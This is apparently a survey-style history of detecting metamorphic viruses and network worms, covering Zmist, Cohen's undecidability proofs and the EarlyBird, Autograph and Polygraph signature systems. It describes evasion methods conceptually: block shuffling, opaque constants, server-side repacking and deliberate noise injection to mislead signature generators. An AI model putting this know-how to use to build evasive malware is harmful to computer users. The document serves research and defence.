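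Scanners could quickly check a file for structural changes. When Zmist used encryption, it enlarged one section of the program by at least 32 kilobytes in memory without enlarging it on disk. Ször and Ferrie called this kind of check geometric detection. But programs that unpack themselves when they start have the same structure, so the check could only identify files that might be infected. Virus writers could also remove such traces between versions. The first version of Zmist marked infected files with the letter Z, and Zombie dropped the mark in the next version.

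Other checks relied on regularities in the engine's output. A virus named Puron always executed the same essential instructions in the same order, with junk between them. A scanner could skip the junk and match the essential instructions in order, but only if it divided the file into instructions correctly. In Ször and Ferrie's example, the bytes BF 66 3D 4D 5A are an instruction that loads a number, but the last four bytes are also the code for a comparison that viruses often make. A plain string search would report the comparison even though the program never makes it.

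Emulators also remained useful once defenders checked for constant values instead of a constant body. ACG, a metamorphic virus for DOS, varied its code heavily, but in one group of copies two registers always held 4A and 1000 when the virus made a certain request to the operating system. Evol disguised the numbers in its code but had to assemble the real ones in working memory before using them. A scanner could stop the emulation at these points and check the values. This worked only if the virus behaved normally in the emulator. Some viruses copied themselves only on certain days, and Ször and Ferrie point out that a test on a Sunday would miss one that spread from Monday to Friday.

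All these methods brought back the separate detection programs that emulation had largely replaced. Some scanners could not receive such a program through their ordinary signature updates, so customers might wait weeks or months for a new version of the product. Detecting a single virus, even one that had never spread among users, could also slow a scanner by 5 to 15%, according to Ször and Ferrie. If these slowdowns simply add up, ten such viruses at 10% each would double the scan time.

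### A test of Zmist detection in Oslo

Some scanners still missed samples of Zmist seven years after its release. Martinsen (2008), in *Detection of Junk Instructions in Computer Viruses*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, cites a February 2008 comparison of 14 products. Only seven caught every sample of Zmist's second version, and eight caught every sample of the fourth.

Martinsen, who worked with the antivirus company Norman, first tried to find the decryptor statistically, by counting how often each type of instruction occurred in 152 clean files and 46 infected ones. The decryptor often did not stand out. In one file it made up only 342 of 40,663 instructions, and in another it used the same types of instruction as ordinary code.

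He then compared decryptors by hand to find features they shared. This took most of the roughly eight months he needed to find a working method. Every decryptor he examined saved the contents of a register before using it, called no other routine and contained no conditional jump except the one that closed its loop. His algorithm followed a program's code from the entry point and raised an alarm when a long enough stretch had all these properties.

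The thesis states that the algorithm detects 100% of the polymorphic version of Zmist, or 94% when errors in disassembly (the translation of bytes into instructions) are counted. The test set consisted of 178 files in which Martinsen had confirmed a decryptor: 52 with the first version of Zmist, three each with the second and third, and 120 with the fourth. The algorithm found 167 of the decryptors. It recognised the other 11 only after he had located them and entered their starting addresses. The 100% figure therefore applies to decryptors that someone has already found, and a working scanner would have achieved 94%. Most of the 11 could be reached only through jumps whose destination he could not determine without running the program, and one was in a function that the program never used.

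The 94% applies only to files with a decryptor. In the first version of Zmist, these make up eight out of nine files that actually contain the virus. If the algorithm does equally well on all of those and misses the rest, it catches about 83% overall. Martinsen suggested an ordinary signature for the unencrypted copies because he thought parts of the body stayed fixed, but he did not test one. He also gave no false-positive rate for the algorithm. As in Bontchev's tests, a perfect score on the samples would not prove that the algorithm recognises every decryptor.

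Martinsen got better results by measuring the distance between junk instructions, which his program identified as those whose results the rest of the code never uses. The median distance in each file averaged about 1,299 in clean files and 20 in infected ones. But 31 of his 225 infected files had fewer than two junk instructions, too few to measure a distance, so this method can miss viruses that use little or no junk.

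The thesis also describes a method by Wing Wong that does not depend on junk code. Wong trained a statistical model on the order of instructions in several generations of a virus, then used it to estimate how likely it was that new code came from the same engine. The drawbacks, according to Martinsen, are slow scanning and errors that depend on the chosen threshold.

### A virus that has to read itself

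In the first part of their December 2004 article, Lakhotia and colleagues argue that metamorphic viruses have a weakness that no amount of skill can remove, because such a virus must analyse its own code before it can rewrite it. Each generation therefore has to analyse the code that the previous one produced. If the engine adds an obfuscation that it cannot analyse, the new copy can no longer change.

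They illustrate this with Netsky.Z, which is not metamorphic. It alters one of its own instructions while it runs, so anyone who only reads the file sees the wrong instruction. A metamorphic engine would misread its own file in the same way. The engine's author must therefore avoid such tricks, mark the code so that the engine recognises them, or give the engine a method for undoing them. A defender can copy whichever approach the author chooses. Lexotan, another of Vecna's viruses, used marks. Beaucamps shows that these were inserted instructions that had no effect but recorded the registers in use at each point, and a scanner could read them just as well.

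The second part of the article applies the idea to Evol. A defender could run Evol's rules backwards, replacing each long sequence with the short one it came from. Because every backward step shortens the code, the process must end, and the scanner could compare the result with a stored minimal version of the virus. Lakhotia and colleagues had not shown that every copy would reduce to the same minimal version, and listed this among their open questions.

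Running a metamorphic engine's rules backwards may not reduce all variants of a virus to the same code. Suppose each letter stands for an instruction, and an engine can replace P with AB and Q with BC. The sequence ABC can then come from either PC or AQ. A scanner that reverses the rules will get one or the other, depending on which pair it tries first, and neither can be shortened further. A defender can set the scanner to treat PC and AQ as the same, but must first find every such conflict in the engine's rules. The virus avoids this problem because its own simplifier only has to keep the code short and working, and doesn't have to produce the same result every time.

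The virus can also locate the start of its own code, whereas a scanner has to separate the virus from the host program. Lakhotia and colleagues left open how to do this too, and Martinsen's results show that it matters, because his algorithm could recognise all 178 decryptors but could not reach 11 of them. The virus also has less work to do. Zmist rewrote its body once per infected machine, while a scanner has to check every file.

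Lakhotia and colleagues admit that the argument also assumes defenders have caught a sample, because they must extract the engine's methods from it. Ordinary signatures require a sample too, so the method is no worse in this respect, but it gives no protection against a new engine.

Finally, a virus can avoid reading its own output if it keeps a master copy. TMC built each new copy from its stored source code, so it could have added any trick to the finished program. But the source stayed the same in every copy, and it appeared in memory when TMC decrypted it. A virus that carries everything it needs must contain either code that it can analyse or a master that it can decrypt, and a defender can exploit either one. This limit does not apply when someone keeps the engine and the master on a private computer and sends out only finished copies.

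### Why metamorphic viruses stayed rare

Ször and Ferrie warned in 2001 that metamorphic worms would cause major problems on company networks. Six years later, Beaucamps found that few viruses used such advanced techniques, and that the ones that did were often buggy and easy to stop. He considered Simile, by then five years old, the most advanced of them.

In June 2002, Virus Bulletin's *As complex as Euler's formula* reported that Simile could now infect both Windows and Linux programs. According to a notice on LinuxSecurity, Symantec had received no samples of this version from customers. Scanners may miss such a virus, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that it was rare. But Simile displayed messages on certain dates, so a large outbreak would probably have been noticed.

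These viruses were rare partly because they were hard to write. To produce a variant, a metamorphic engine had to disassemble machine code, analyze it well enough to change it safely, and reassemble it. Few people managed this. Vecna, Zombie and The Mental Driller wrote four of the five main viruses in the line from Regswap to Simile, and the fifth, Bistro, used Zombie's engine.

A mistake in rewriting could also make a copy crash or be passed on to its descendants. Evol stopped rewriting when it reached an instruction it did not recognize. Zmist was unusually reliable because it was selective, and Ferrie and Ször saw no crashes in their tests. It ran only on machines with at least 16 megabytes of memory, and it infected only programs smaller than 448 kilobytes that had a familiar layout and still contained a list of their internal addresses. It skipped files in which it could not tell code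 from data.

Meanwhile, there were easier ways to get past a scanner. Ször and Ferrie observed that people with little skill were assembling email worms from code they found on the internet. Beaucamps notes that a virus could spread very widely in a few hours or a day, and a signature that arrived after that was too late even if the code never changed. Hybris, a worm that Vecna wrote with help from Zombie and others, could download new parts of itself. They had written a part that infected files metamorphically, but by September 2001 it had appeared only as a test.

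Later malware writers had their own servers repack the code before sending it out, which gave them much of the same variety for less effort. Because the repacking engine stayed on the server, it could be as large and slow as they liked, and defenders no longer received a copy of it with every sample.

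## What has been proved about detecting changing code, 1984 to 2008

In 1984, years before the first polymorphic virus appeared, Fred Cohen proved that no program can decide without error which other programs are viruses. Later papers extended his result to particular viruses that change their code. These theorems concern detectors that make no errors, or the hardest cases such a detector could meet. Real scanners make errors, so the theorems matter in practice only if users would notice the unavoidable errors.

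### Cohen's contradictory virus

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs "by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself". He had already published his proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). It works by contradiction:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect detector, D. For any program, D finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
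2. Then someone else can write a program named CV that contains a copy of D and applies it to CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.
4. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Suppose D flags a file as a virus if it contains the string TEAPOT. A program that includes a copy of D also includes that string, so D flags it. The program then does nothing, so the alarm is false. If D stored the string in scrambled form, it would not flag the program, and the program would spread.

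Such a question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every input. Individual cases may still be easy. An analyst who reads CV can see what it does, and a programmer can improve D so that it judges CV correctly. But someone can then build a new CV around the improved detector.

Cohen also showed that no program can always decide whether two variants of a virus do the same thing. Suppose a program E could. Then someone could write two variants that differ in one line and that both run E to compare themselves. If E reports that they are equivalent, the first prints 1 and the second prints 0, so they are not equivalent. If E reports that they are different, neither prints anything, so they behave identically.

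This second result limits the normal forms that Fiñones and Fernandez later proposed for metamorphic viruses. A scanner that reduced all equivalent programs to the same form could decide equivalence by comparing the results, so no scanner can do this for every program. A scanner may still be able to do it for the output of one particular engine.

Predicting a program's behaviour is no easier than judging its appearance. Cohen's example is a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. It counts as a virus under his definition, but it produces the new version only when given a certain input, so a detector would have to judge the input. The definition is so broad that a perfect detector based on it would flag legitimate compilers.

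### A virus that no detector fits exactly

Cohen's theorem means that every detector fails on some virus, but it leaves open whether each virus has a perfect detector of its own. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, proved that some viruses have no error-free detector, even if the defender has a sample and understands it completely. Cohen's statement that every virus can be detected by some scheme is therefore false if the scheme may not make mistakes.

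They treat a polymorphic virus as the set of all its forms, each of which can eventually produce all the others. A program detects the virus if it always finishes and answers "yes" for exactly the programs in this set.

Their example, W, consists of a fixed part and a subroutine. When a copy of W runs, the fixed part applies the subroutine to the whole copy. If the subroutine returns "yes", the copy stops. Otherwise it spreads, and a random program replaces the subroutine in the new copy. In the original copy, the subroutine always returns "no".

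A random program can be any program, including any detector for W. Suppose a program has W's fixed part and a detector C as its subroutine. If C classifies this program as belonging to W, the program stops, so it does not belong. Otherwise the program spreads, so it does belong. C is therefore wrong about this program, and the same argument applies to every other detector. A second version of the virus goes through all possible programs in turn instead of using random numbers.

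Chess and White also considered a looser standard, under which a detector may confuse W with other viruses. Their result still holds, because a program that merely stops is not a virus of any kind.

W would make a poor virus, because random programs rarely do anything useful and most copies would crash or hang. It would also be easy to catch, because W replaces only its subroutine and an ordinary signature for the fixed part would match every copy it writes this way. The signature would also match programs that have the same fixed part but stop without spreading. The theorem makes these false positives unavoidable, but Chess and White remark that no user would object to them.

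Chess and White considered the immediate practical impact of both theorems small. Researchers can dismiss any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown" without studying it, and they can't assume that a sample is always enough to build a detector with no false positives. But users need only a scanner that catches every working copy of a virus and flags almost none of the harmless programs that exist on people's computers. Chess and White asked theorists to formally define this looser kind of detection.

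### Three conditions and a finite computer

Both proofs rule out a detector that always finishes, misses no virus and flags nothing harmless. Any two of these conditions are easy to meet. A scanner that flags every file always finishes and misses nothing, while one that flags no file always finishes and raises no false alarms. A scanner could also run each program in an emulator until the program infected something. If the program's behaviour did not depend on outside input, this scanner would catch every virus and flag nothing harmless. But it would never finish with a harmless program that kept running, so the emulators of the 1990s needed a time limit.

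The proofs also assume that programs may use unlimited time and memory. Bueno, Compton and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, object that real computers have neither. They studied whether a detector can tell if a program unpacks itself, which means it overwrites its own code or executes data as code, as polymorphic viruses do. This is undecidable for programs with unlimited memory but decidable if memory is limited.

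A computer with a fixed amount of memory can be in only a finite number of states. A detector could therefore follow a program until the program stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would only repeat itself. Cohen's contradiction does not arise, because the detector needs more time or memory than the programs it examines may use, so none of them can run it. But this does not make perfect detection practical, because even 64 bytes of memory can hold 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, different combinations of values.

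### Spinellis and the cost of certainty

When Bueno and colleagues also limited the program's running time, they found that detecting unpacking was NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, because a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving all the others. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, though most computer scientists believe none does.

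The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. For example, "(A or B) and not A" is true when A is false and B is true. Each additional variable doubles the number of combinations. With 60 variables, a computer that tried a billion combinations per second could need more than 36 years. Cleverer methods solve many large formulas quickly, but no known method is quick for all of them.

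Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete*, used satisfiability to show that recognising a known virus of limited length can be NP-complete. Finding a fixed string is easy by comparison, taking at most as many steps as the length of the file plus the length of the string.

His virus has three parts: a replication routine containing a formula, a counter, and a flag that records whether any combination of values tried so far has made the formula true. Each generation tries the combination that corresponds to the counter, updates the flag and adds one to the counter. The table shows this process for the formula "(A or B) and not A".

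| Counter in the parent | A | B | Formula | Flag in the child | Counter in the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | no | 1 |
| 1 | true | false | false | no | 2 |
| 2 | false | true | true | yes | 3 |
| 3 | true | true | false | yes | 4 |

Suppose a detector receives a file with this routine, the flag "yes" and the counter at 4. The file is a descendant of the original only if some combination makes the formula true. If a detector could always classify such files quickly and correctly, someone could use it to solve any satisfiability problem by building the formula into a virus of this kind and testing whether a last-generation file with the flag "yes" descends from it.

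As with W, detection becomes easy if some false positives are allowed. The replication routine never changes, so Spinellis suggests treating every file that contains it as infected, whatever the flag and counter are. This takes time proportional to the length of the file. The only false positives are files with a combination of flag and counter that the virus could never produce.

The hard cases would also take very long to arise. With 60 variables, the virus reaches its last generation after 2⁶⁰ steps, which would take about 36 billion years at one generation per second. The theorem therefore concerns a question that someone could put to a detector but that would never come up in an outbreak.

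Spinellis left open the more practical question of whether metamorphic viruses could change so much that any usable pattern would either miss them or match many legitimate files. Short patterns already produce false matches. He estimated that an 18-gigabyte disk full of MP3 files probably contains any given four-byte sequence.

### Borello and Mé's shuffled blocks

Borello and Mé (2008), in *Code obfuscation techniques for metamorphic viruses*, tried to prove a similar result for an engine closer to real ones such as Zmist and Simile. They started from Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute, so no scanner can recognise exactly the programs that do the same thing as a given virus. They therefore considered only variants produced by one kind of rewriting.

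Borello and Mé's engine cuts a program into blocks and shuffles them, as Zperm did. Zperm linked its blocks with jumps that a scanner could follow, but here each block ends with a choice between two destinations, only one of which continues the original program. The choice depends on values that the program sets when it runs, so reading the file alone does not show which destination is the right one.

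They proved that deciding whether one program is a shuffled version of another in this sense is NP-complete. The proof again turns a formula into a program, this time distributing the formula's conditions over the program's blocks. Each block leads to its proper successor only if the chosen values satisfy all the conditions assigned to it. The blocks can run in their original order only if a single choice of values satisfies the whole formula. A scanner that could always recognise the shuffled program quickly could therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

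As an example, they split the opening code of Simile into five blocks and added two dummy blocks. Six yes-or-no values control the path through the result, which gives 64 combinations. They held the two values for the dummy blocks fixed and worked through the remaining 16 combinations:

| Outcome | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The program loops forever | 7 |
| The program fails with an error | 6 |
| The program finishes with a wrong result | 2 |
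| The program does what the original did | 1 |

A scanner could try 16 combinations easily, but every additional block doubles the number.

The theorem covers only static analysis and assumes that the program could take every path through its code. Static analysis often assumes this, although some paths in real programs are impossible. Like the earlier theorems, it concerns exact detection. Borello and Mé also admit that existing viruses cannot use the scheme. A virus that carried the engine would first have to undo its own shuffling, a problem that Lakhotia and colleagues had described four years earlier. Keeping the engine on the attacker's computer avoids this difficulty.

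### A test of provably hard viruses

Venkatachalam and Stamp built a separate generator of this kind in *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*. It cut a virus into blocks of about six instructions, shuffled them, linked them with conditional jumps and optionally added junk code. The McAfee and Avast scanners they used detected the original virus but none of the variants.

They then tried the hidden Markov model from *Hunting for metamorphic engines* (Wong and Stamp, 2006), a statistical model of instruction order. It scores each file by how closely it resembles the training examples, without running the file.

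In the experiment they describe in detail, Venkatachalam and Stamp generated 200 variants of one virus and divided them into five groups of 40. They trained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth together with 40 harmless programs, repeating this until each group had served as the test set. In every round, a suitable threshold separated the scores of the variants from those of the harmless programs with no misses and no false positives. When they added 40 unrelated viruses, some scored well above the harmless programs, but a threshold could still pick out the variants without error.

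The test was small for a scanner that must work on millions of computers. A detector that wrongly flagged 7% of harmless programs would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 40. A tester would need about 3,000 harmless programs and no false alarms to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the limit Symantec set for its signatures. The harmless files also came from a single collection of utilities, and the researchers could see the scores before they chose a threshold.

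Still, the result is compatible with Borello and Mé's theorem. The proof concerns a detector that must decide whether a file is a shuffled version of a particular virus. The statistical detector only measures whether the code resembles the generator's output, without recovering the original order of the blocks. Shuffling blocks of six instructions leaves most instructions next to their old neighbours. The detector would probably flag a program that had similar statistics but was not a variant, but such programs seem to be rare. Venkatachalam and Stamp argue that the theorem's formal definition of static analysis is much narrower than the usual meaning of the term.

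Attackers can change the statistics too. Lin (2009), in *Hunting for Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, built a generator to defeat this type of detector, and the existing models failed to detect its output. No theorem had ruled out the detector's success on the old generator or guaranteed it on a new one.

### Observing the program instead of reading it

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, examined scanners that compare the effects of code, rather than its exact wording, with a template of malicious behaviour. Such a scanner must determine where each jump leads and which data each instruction uses. Moser and colleagues replaced the fixed values that specify these locations with opaque constants, code that always calculates the same number in a way that is hard to recognise without running it.

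In one version, the program evaluates a formula with randomly chosen values, but no values can make the formula true, so the result is always false. To be certain of this without running the program, a scanner must prove that the formula has no solution, which can be as hard as any satisfiability problem. A scanner might instead try a few random inputs and guess that the result never changes, so Moser and colleagues added some formulas that do have a solution and made the program supply it at the right moment.

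Their tool modified compiled Windows and Linux programs without access to the source code. They report that the modified programs still ran and evaded advanced detectors. The tool needed only a simpler kind of opaque constant, with no proof of hardness, so detectors can fail long before they reach a theoretical limit.

Moser and colleagues concluded that defenders must also observe programs while they run. Attackers cannot use hard formulas to hide a jump's destination during a run, because the processor has to calculate the destination before jumping, and an observer can record it. But the observer sees only what happens in that run, and Cohen's theorem rules out a general method for predicting what the program will do later.

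### Limiting spread without recognising the virus

Cohen also analysed how to contain viruses that nobody can detect. In *Computer Viruses*, he argues that a virus can spread widely only if a system's users can share information, pass on what they receive, and run information as a program. If A can share with B and B with C, a virus can get from A to C even if the two never exchange anything directly.

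Removing any of these conditions limits the spread, no matter how the virus changes its code. If a network consists of sections that exchange nothing, an infection stays in the section where it began. Cohen called this policy isolationism and considered it the only provably safe one at the time, but unacceptable for people who want to benefit from each other's work. Allowing only a fixed set of approved programs avoids the undecidable question, because checking a file against a list is easy. But Cohen pointed out that an unchangeable interpreter, such as one for BASIC, can still run a virus written in the language it interprets.

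He also described a compromise that limits how far information may travel. Each file carries a count of how many times users have passed it on, and the system refuses to use files whose count exceeds a set limit. With a limit of one, a user has to trust only the people who share files with them directly, not everyone those people trust. When a program combines several files, the result takes the highest of their counts, so more and more harmless files reach the limit over time. More precise tracking would keep some of these files usable, but Cohen notes that tracking information flow exactly is NP-complete.

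In five experiments on a Unix system in 1983, Cohen's virus gained full control in under an hour each time, and once in less than five minutes. He suggested counting events that are rare in normal use and raising an alarm when they become too frequent. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, but only by making the virus spread more slowly.

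## Stopping worms on the network by content or by traffic, 2001 to 2007

On 19 July 2001 the Code-Red v2 worm began to spread between web servers that ran a vulnerable version of Microsoft's IIS software. Each infected server probed random internet addresses and took over any vulnerable server it reached, without anyone having to open a file. Moore, Shannon and colleagues report in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) that the worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Administrators responded manually, some by blocking all incoming web traffic and others by setting their routers to drop connections containing a string known from the worm, so that their public websites could stay open. These filters protected parts of the internet but did not stop the outbreak.

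Network filters block a worm in transit, which keeps infected machines from infecting others but does not clean them. A filter can identify a worm by its content, the sender's address, or its pattern of connections. Only content filtering depends on what the code looks like.

### How much time a filter has

Moore and colleagues compared content filtering with address blocking, in which participants ignore all traffic from machines known to be infected. They modelled the worm as an epidemic. If i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, it grows at the rate

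di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here β is the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. For a worm that picks addresses at random,

β = r × N / 2³²

where r is the number of probes per second, N the number of vulnerable machines and 2³² the number of possible addresses. Code-Red sent about 10 probes per second and had 360,000 potential victims. One probe in about 11,930 therefore succeeded, and an infected machine found a vulnerable one every 20 minutes on average. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected machines would double about every 14 minutes.

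A worm that happens to find vulnerable machines early can infect far more of them than average. In simulations, Code-Red infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but the researchers could be 95% confident only that it would infect no more than 80%. They judged every defence by the 95% confidence level because a system designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

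In the most favourable scenario, every machine took part and learned of each infection at the same moment. Address blocking kept Code-Red below 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours if it reacted within 20 minutes. An infected machine took 20 minutes on average to find its next victim, so a faster system cuts most machines off before they can infect another.

Content filtering could take two hours to begin. By then, the worm would on average have spread from one machine to about 400, roughly 0.1% of the vulnerable population. The filter would then stop every copy, including those sent by machines that nobody had yet identified as infected.

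Faster worms must be stopped much sooner. At 100 probes per second, address blocking had to start within 3 minutes to keep infections below 10% of vulnerable machines, while content filtering had to start within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes per second, even content filtering had to start within about 2 minutes. An analyst who needs hours to write a signature is too slow for any of these worms.

### When one signature does not fit every copy

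Content filtering gains this extra time only if one signature matches every copy. In a footnote, Moore and colleagues note that a polymorphic worm might require a separate signature for each infected machine, in which case content filtering would work no better than address blocking. For Code-Red, the time allowed to react would drop from two hours to 20 minutes. If the code changed with every infection attempt, content filtering would do worse than address blocking, because the sender's address would stay the same.

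A worm doesn't have to change that much to escape. Suppose each infected machine would infect 10 others before its owner disconnected it. A filter that stops a share f of all attempts reduces this number to

10 × (1 − f)

Suppose each infected machine would infect 10 others if there were no filter. The outbreak shrinks only if that average falls below 1, so the filter must stop more than 90% of attempts. At 95%, each infected machine infects 0.5 others on average, and the worm dies out. If a mutation lets 15% of attempts through, the average rises to 1.5, and an outbreak that began with one infection produces about 58 new ones in its tenth round. A signature that catches 85% of copies would therefore not contain this worm, even though that rate would be respectable in a scanner test.

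The calculation assumes that the worm mutates afresh each time, so the same 15% applies in every round. If copies pass on the feature that got them through, the result is worse, because the next generation descends entirely from copies the filter missed, and the filter may stop none of them.

In Moore and colleagues' model, nobody cleans or disconnects infected machines, so any leak in the filter lets the worm keep growing, only more slowly. With 15% of infection attempts getting through, Code-Red infections would double about every 92 minutes instead of every 14. The slower growth would give people time to disconnect machines.

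### How many networks must take part

In practice, many networks would not install the filters, so Moore and colleagues also simulated partial participation. They took 11,582 separately run networks from a routing table dated the day of the Code-Red outbreak and placed 338,652 of the machines that Code-Red had infected in the networks they belonged to. They then applied content filtering with a reaction time of two hours.

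If the customers of 75% of these networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm still reached over 25% of vulnerable machines. The worm spread much less when large internet providers filtered everything that crossed their networks. The 20 largest providers could confine it to a minority of machines, and the 40 largest to less than 5%. A customer's filter covers only traffic to and from that customer, whereas the ten largest providers alone carried traffic on almost 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines.

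Small gaps in coverage mattered when the worm was fast. Even if the 100 largest providers all took part and reacted in under a second, a worm sending 100 probes per second could infect 18% of vulnerable machines within a day through the 0.3% of routes between networks that those providers did not cover. Like mutation, such gaps let some infection attempts past the filter, though the copies are unchanged.

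These figures are for random scanning on the internet of 2001. Moore and colleagues treated the results as the minimum a defence must achieve. They concluded that a system would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all internet routes, and would be very hard to build.

### EarlyBird and its automatic signatures

Researchers next tried to automate the signatures. Singh, Estan and colleagues, in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (2004), describe a system named EarlyBird that didn't need to know anything about a worm in advance. It relied on two regularities: part of a worm's content repeats in every copy, and many machines send this content to many others. EarlyBird processed network traffic as follows:

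1. It divided the content of each packet into overlapping strings of 40 bytes and noted which type of service each packet was addressed to.
2. It counted how often each string appeared within a minute and dropped the rare ones. In one measurement, which treated each packet as a single string, over 97% appeared no more than twice.
3. For the remaining strings, it counted how many different machines had sent and received them.
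4. If both counts exceeded 30, it reported the string as a signature, which a filter could begin to use within seconds.

The number of senders and receivers distinguishes worms from ordinary repeated traffic. A mail program may send the same user name to the same server all day, but only two machines are involved. A message to a large mailing list reaches many machines from only two senders. The table shows five strings that EarlyBird picked out of a recorded trace when Singh and colleagues lowered the threshold to 10.

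| Source of the string | Senders | Receivers | Above 30 for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm | 3,328 | 23,607 | yes |
| Opaserv worm | 180 | 21,033 | yes |
| Blaster worm | 1,690 | 17 | no |
| Message that Mac OS X sends when it closes a connection | 33 | 136 | yes |
| Email header | 12 | 11 | no |

A threshold of 30 would have missed Blaster in this trace and raised a false alarm about Apple's operating system. With a threshold of 2, EarlyBird found Slammer within one second instead of five, but it also reported about a hundred times as many strings, most of them probably harmless.

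EarlyBird monitored about 5,000 machines on the network of the University of California, San Diego, for eight months and detected every worm outbreak reported on public security mailing lists in that time. In May 2004 it detected a worm named Kibvu.B after only 37 infection attempts in 40 minutes, long before any public report. Most false alarms came from standard phrases in web and email traffic, which the researchers could put on a list of exceptions. Spam and popular files on the BitTorrent file-sharing network were harder to exclude because, like worms, they travel from many machines to many others.

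This test used live traffic, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the worms were easy to detect. Singh and colleagues note that every worm up to then had contained at least 400 unchanging bytes. To keep up with the traffic, EarlyBird tracked only one in 64 of the possible 40-byte strings, chosen by a mathematical fingerprint. A worm with 400 unchanging bytes contains 361 overlapping strings of that length, so the chance that EarlyBird tracked at least one was 99.64%. The chance was 92% with 200 unchanging bytes and one in 64 with exactly 40. A worm whose longest unchanging stretch was shorter than 40 bytes contained no repeated string that EarlyBird could detect.

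Singh and colleagues called this threat fundamental "in the limit". Encryption of ordinary network connections posed the same problem, because a worm could travel inside the encrypted traffic. They also warned that an attacker who knew the text of an unpublished document could send parts of it around the network as a worm would, causing the filter to block the document when it came out.

### Autograph and the cost of short signatures

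*Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) first looked for machines that had tried and failed to connect to several addresses, as a randomly scanning worm does. It then searched only the traffic from these machines for common content. This left less harmless traffic to analyze, but Autograph could not detect email worms, which find their victims in address books. It also missed Slammer, which sent its probes without first setting up a connection.

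Autograph cut the suspicious traffic into blocks wherever a certain byte pattern occurred, instead of at fixed intervals, so that inserted bytes changed only the blocks near them. For example, inserting an extra A into TEAPOT changes every block of TEAPOT SAUCER SPOON if the text is cut every six characters, but only the first block if it is cut after each space. Autograph made the most common block a signature, set aside the traffic that matched it, and repeated this until its signatures covered a chosen share of the suspicious traffic.

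On one day of traffic from a research institute in Berkeley, Autograph's signatures caught every known worm connection and no harmless ones when it was set to cover between 90% and 94.8% of the suspicious pool. Above that range, it began to make signatures from harmless traffic, which made up about 5% of the pool. Kim and Karp tested the signatures on the same day's traffic they were made from, and they warn that the right range would differ elsewhere.

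They also simulated how much faster sites could collect worm samples by cooperating. In an outbreak like Code-Red, a typical site working alone needed over 9,000 seconds to collect five samples, and by then the worm had infected more than a quarter of all vulnerable machines. With 63 sites, the first to collect five samples did so shortly before 4,000 seconds, when fewer than 1% of the machines were infected. If the sites also told one another which addresses were scanning them, the time fell to about 1,500 seconds.

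Kim and Karp did not yet know of any polymorphic or metamorphic internet worm, so they imitated one. They replaced the content of the worm Code-RedII with random bytes, except for the web request command and a 56-byte sequence that triggered the vulnerability. Autograph could still find a signature if it used small blocks, but small blocks also match harmless traffic more often. Symantec's engineers faced the same trade-off with files.

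### Bytes the exploit needs

The 56 bytes in this test had to stay the same because the attack would not have worked without them. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) describes a system built on this observation. A virus that waits in a file for someone to run it can change every byte, as long as the result still works, but a network worm must first exploit a flaw in someone else's program, and only certain input triggers that flaw.

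Newsome and colleagues found two main sources of bytes that must stay constant. A request usually has to contain particular keywords to reach the faulty part of the program. It also has to overwrite a value in memory with an address that redirects the program, and often only a few addresses will work. For the technique Code-Red used, a public database listed six addresses that worked on both of the first two releases of Windows 2000. Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen known vulnerabilities and found that nearly all required some constant content.

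These fragments are too short to serve as signatures on their own. The keywords occur in ordinary requests, and the usable part of the address may be only two bytes long. In 10,000 random bytes, a given pair of bytes turns up with a probability of about 14%. Newsome and colleagues did find such address bytes in harmless web traffic. Their system, Polygraph, therefore combined several fragments in one of three ways:

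- All the fragments must occur, in any order.
- All the fragments must occur in a particular order.
- Each fragment earns points, and the request matches if the total exceeds a threshold.

The scoring method gives each fragment a score equal to the logarithm of its frequency in suspicious traffic divided by its frequency in harmless traffic. Suppose every worm sample contains two fragments, and one also occurs in half of all harmless requests while the other occurs in one out of a thousand. With logarithms to base 2, the first scores 1 point and the second about 10. The system can set the threshold so that the common fragment alone never triggers an alarm.

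Newsome and colleagues tested Polygraph with the worm's own code filled with random bytes, so that it could not benefit from a weak mutation engine. They report low rates of misses and false positives. Real engines of the time were weaker than this test assumed. When the team generated 100 versions of the same code with an engine named Clet, all 100 decryptors shared several strings.

### Misleading the signature generators

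Polygraph learned its signatures from a pool of traffic that another program had judged suspicious, and some of this traffic was bound to be harmless. Its developers reported that it could still generate useful signatures if up to 80% of the pool was such noise. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues found that 50% could be enough to prevent useful signatures if the worm itself produced the noise to mislead the system. They demonstrated this against Polygraph in simulations and argued that the problem affects any system that learns from traffic without checking how the samples got into the pool. They also noted that some vulnerabilities might accept so many different values that the worm would need no constant bytes.

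In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song and colleagues concluded that the decryptors in injected code can vary too widely for any practical model to cover them, and that describing normal traffic was a more promising defence. This weakens the case for systems that look for typical attack code, but it does not refute Polygraph's main idea, which relied on the bytes needed to exploit the flaw and treated the rest of the worm as random.

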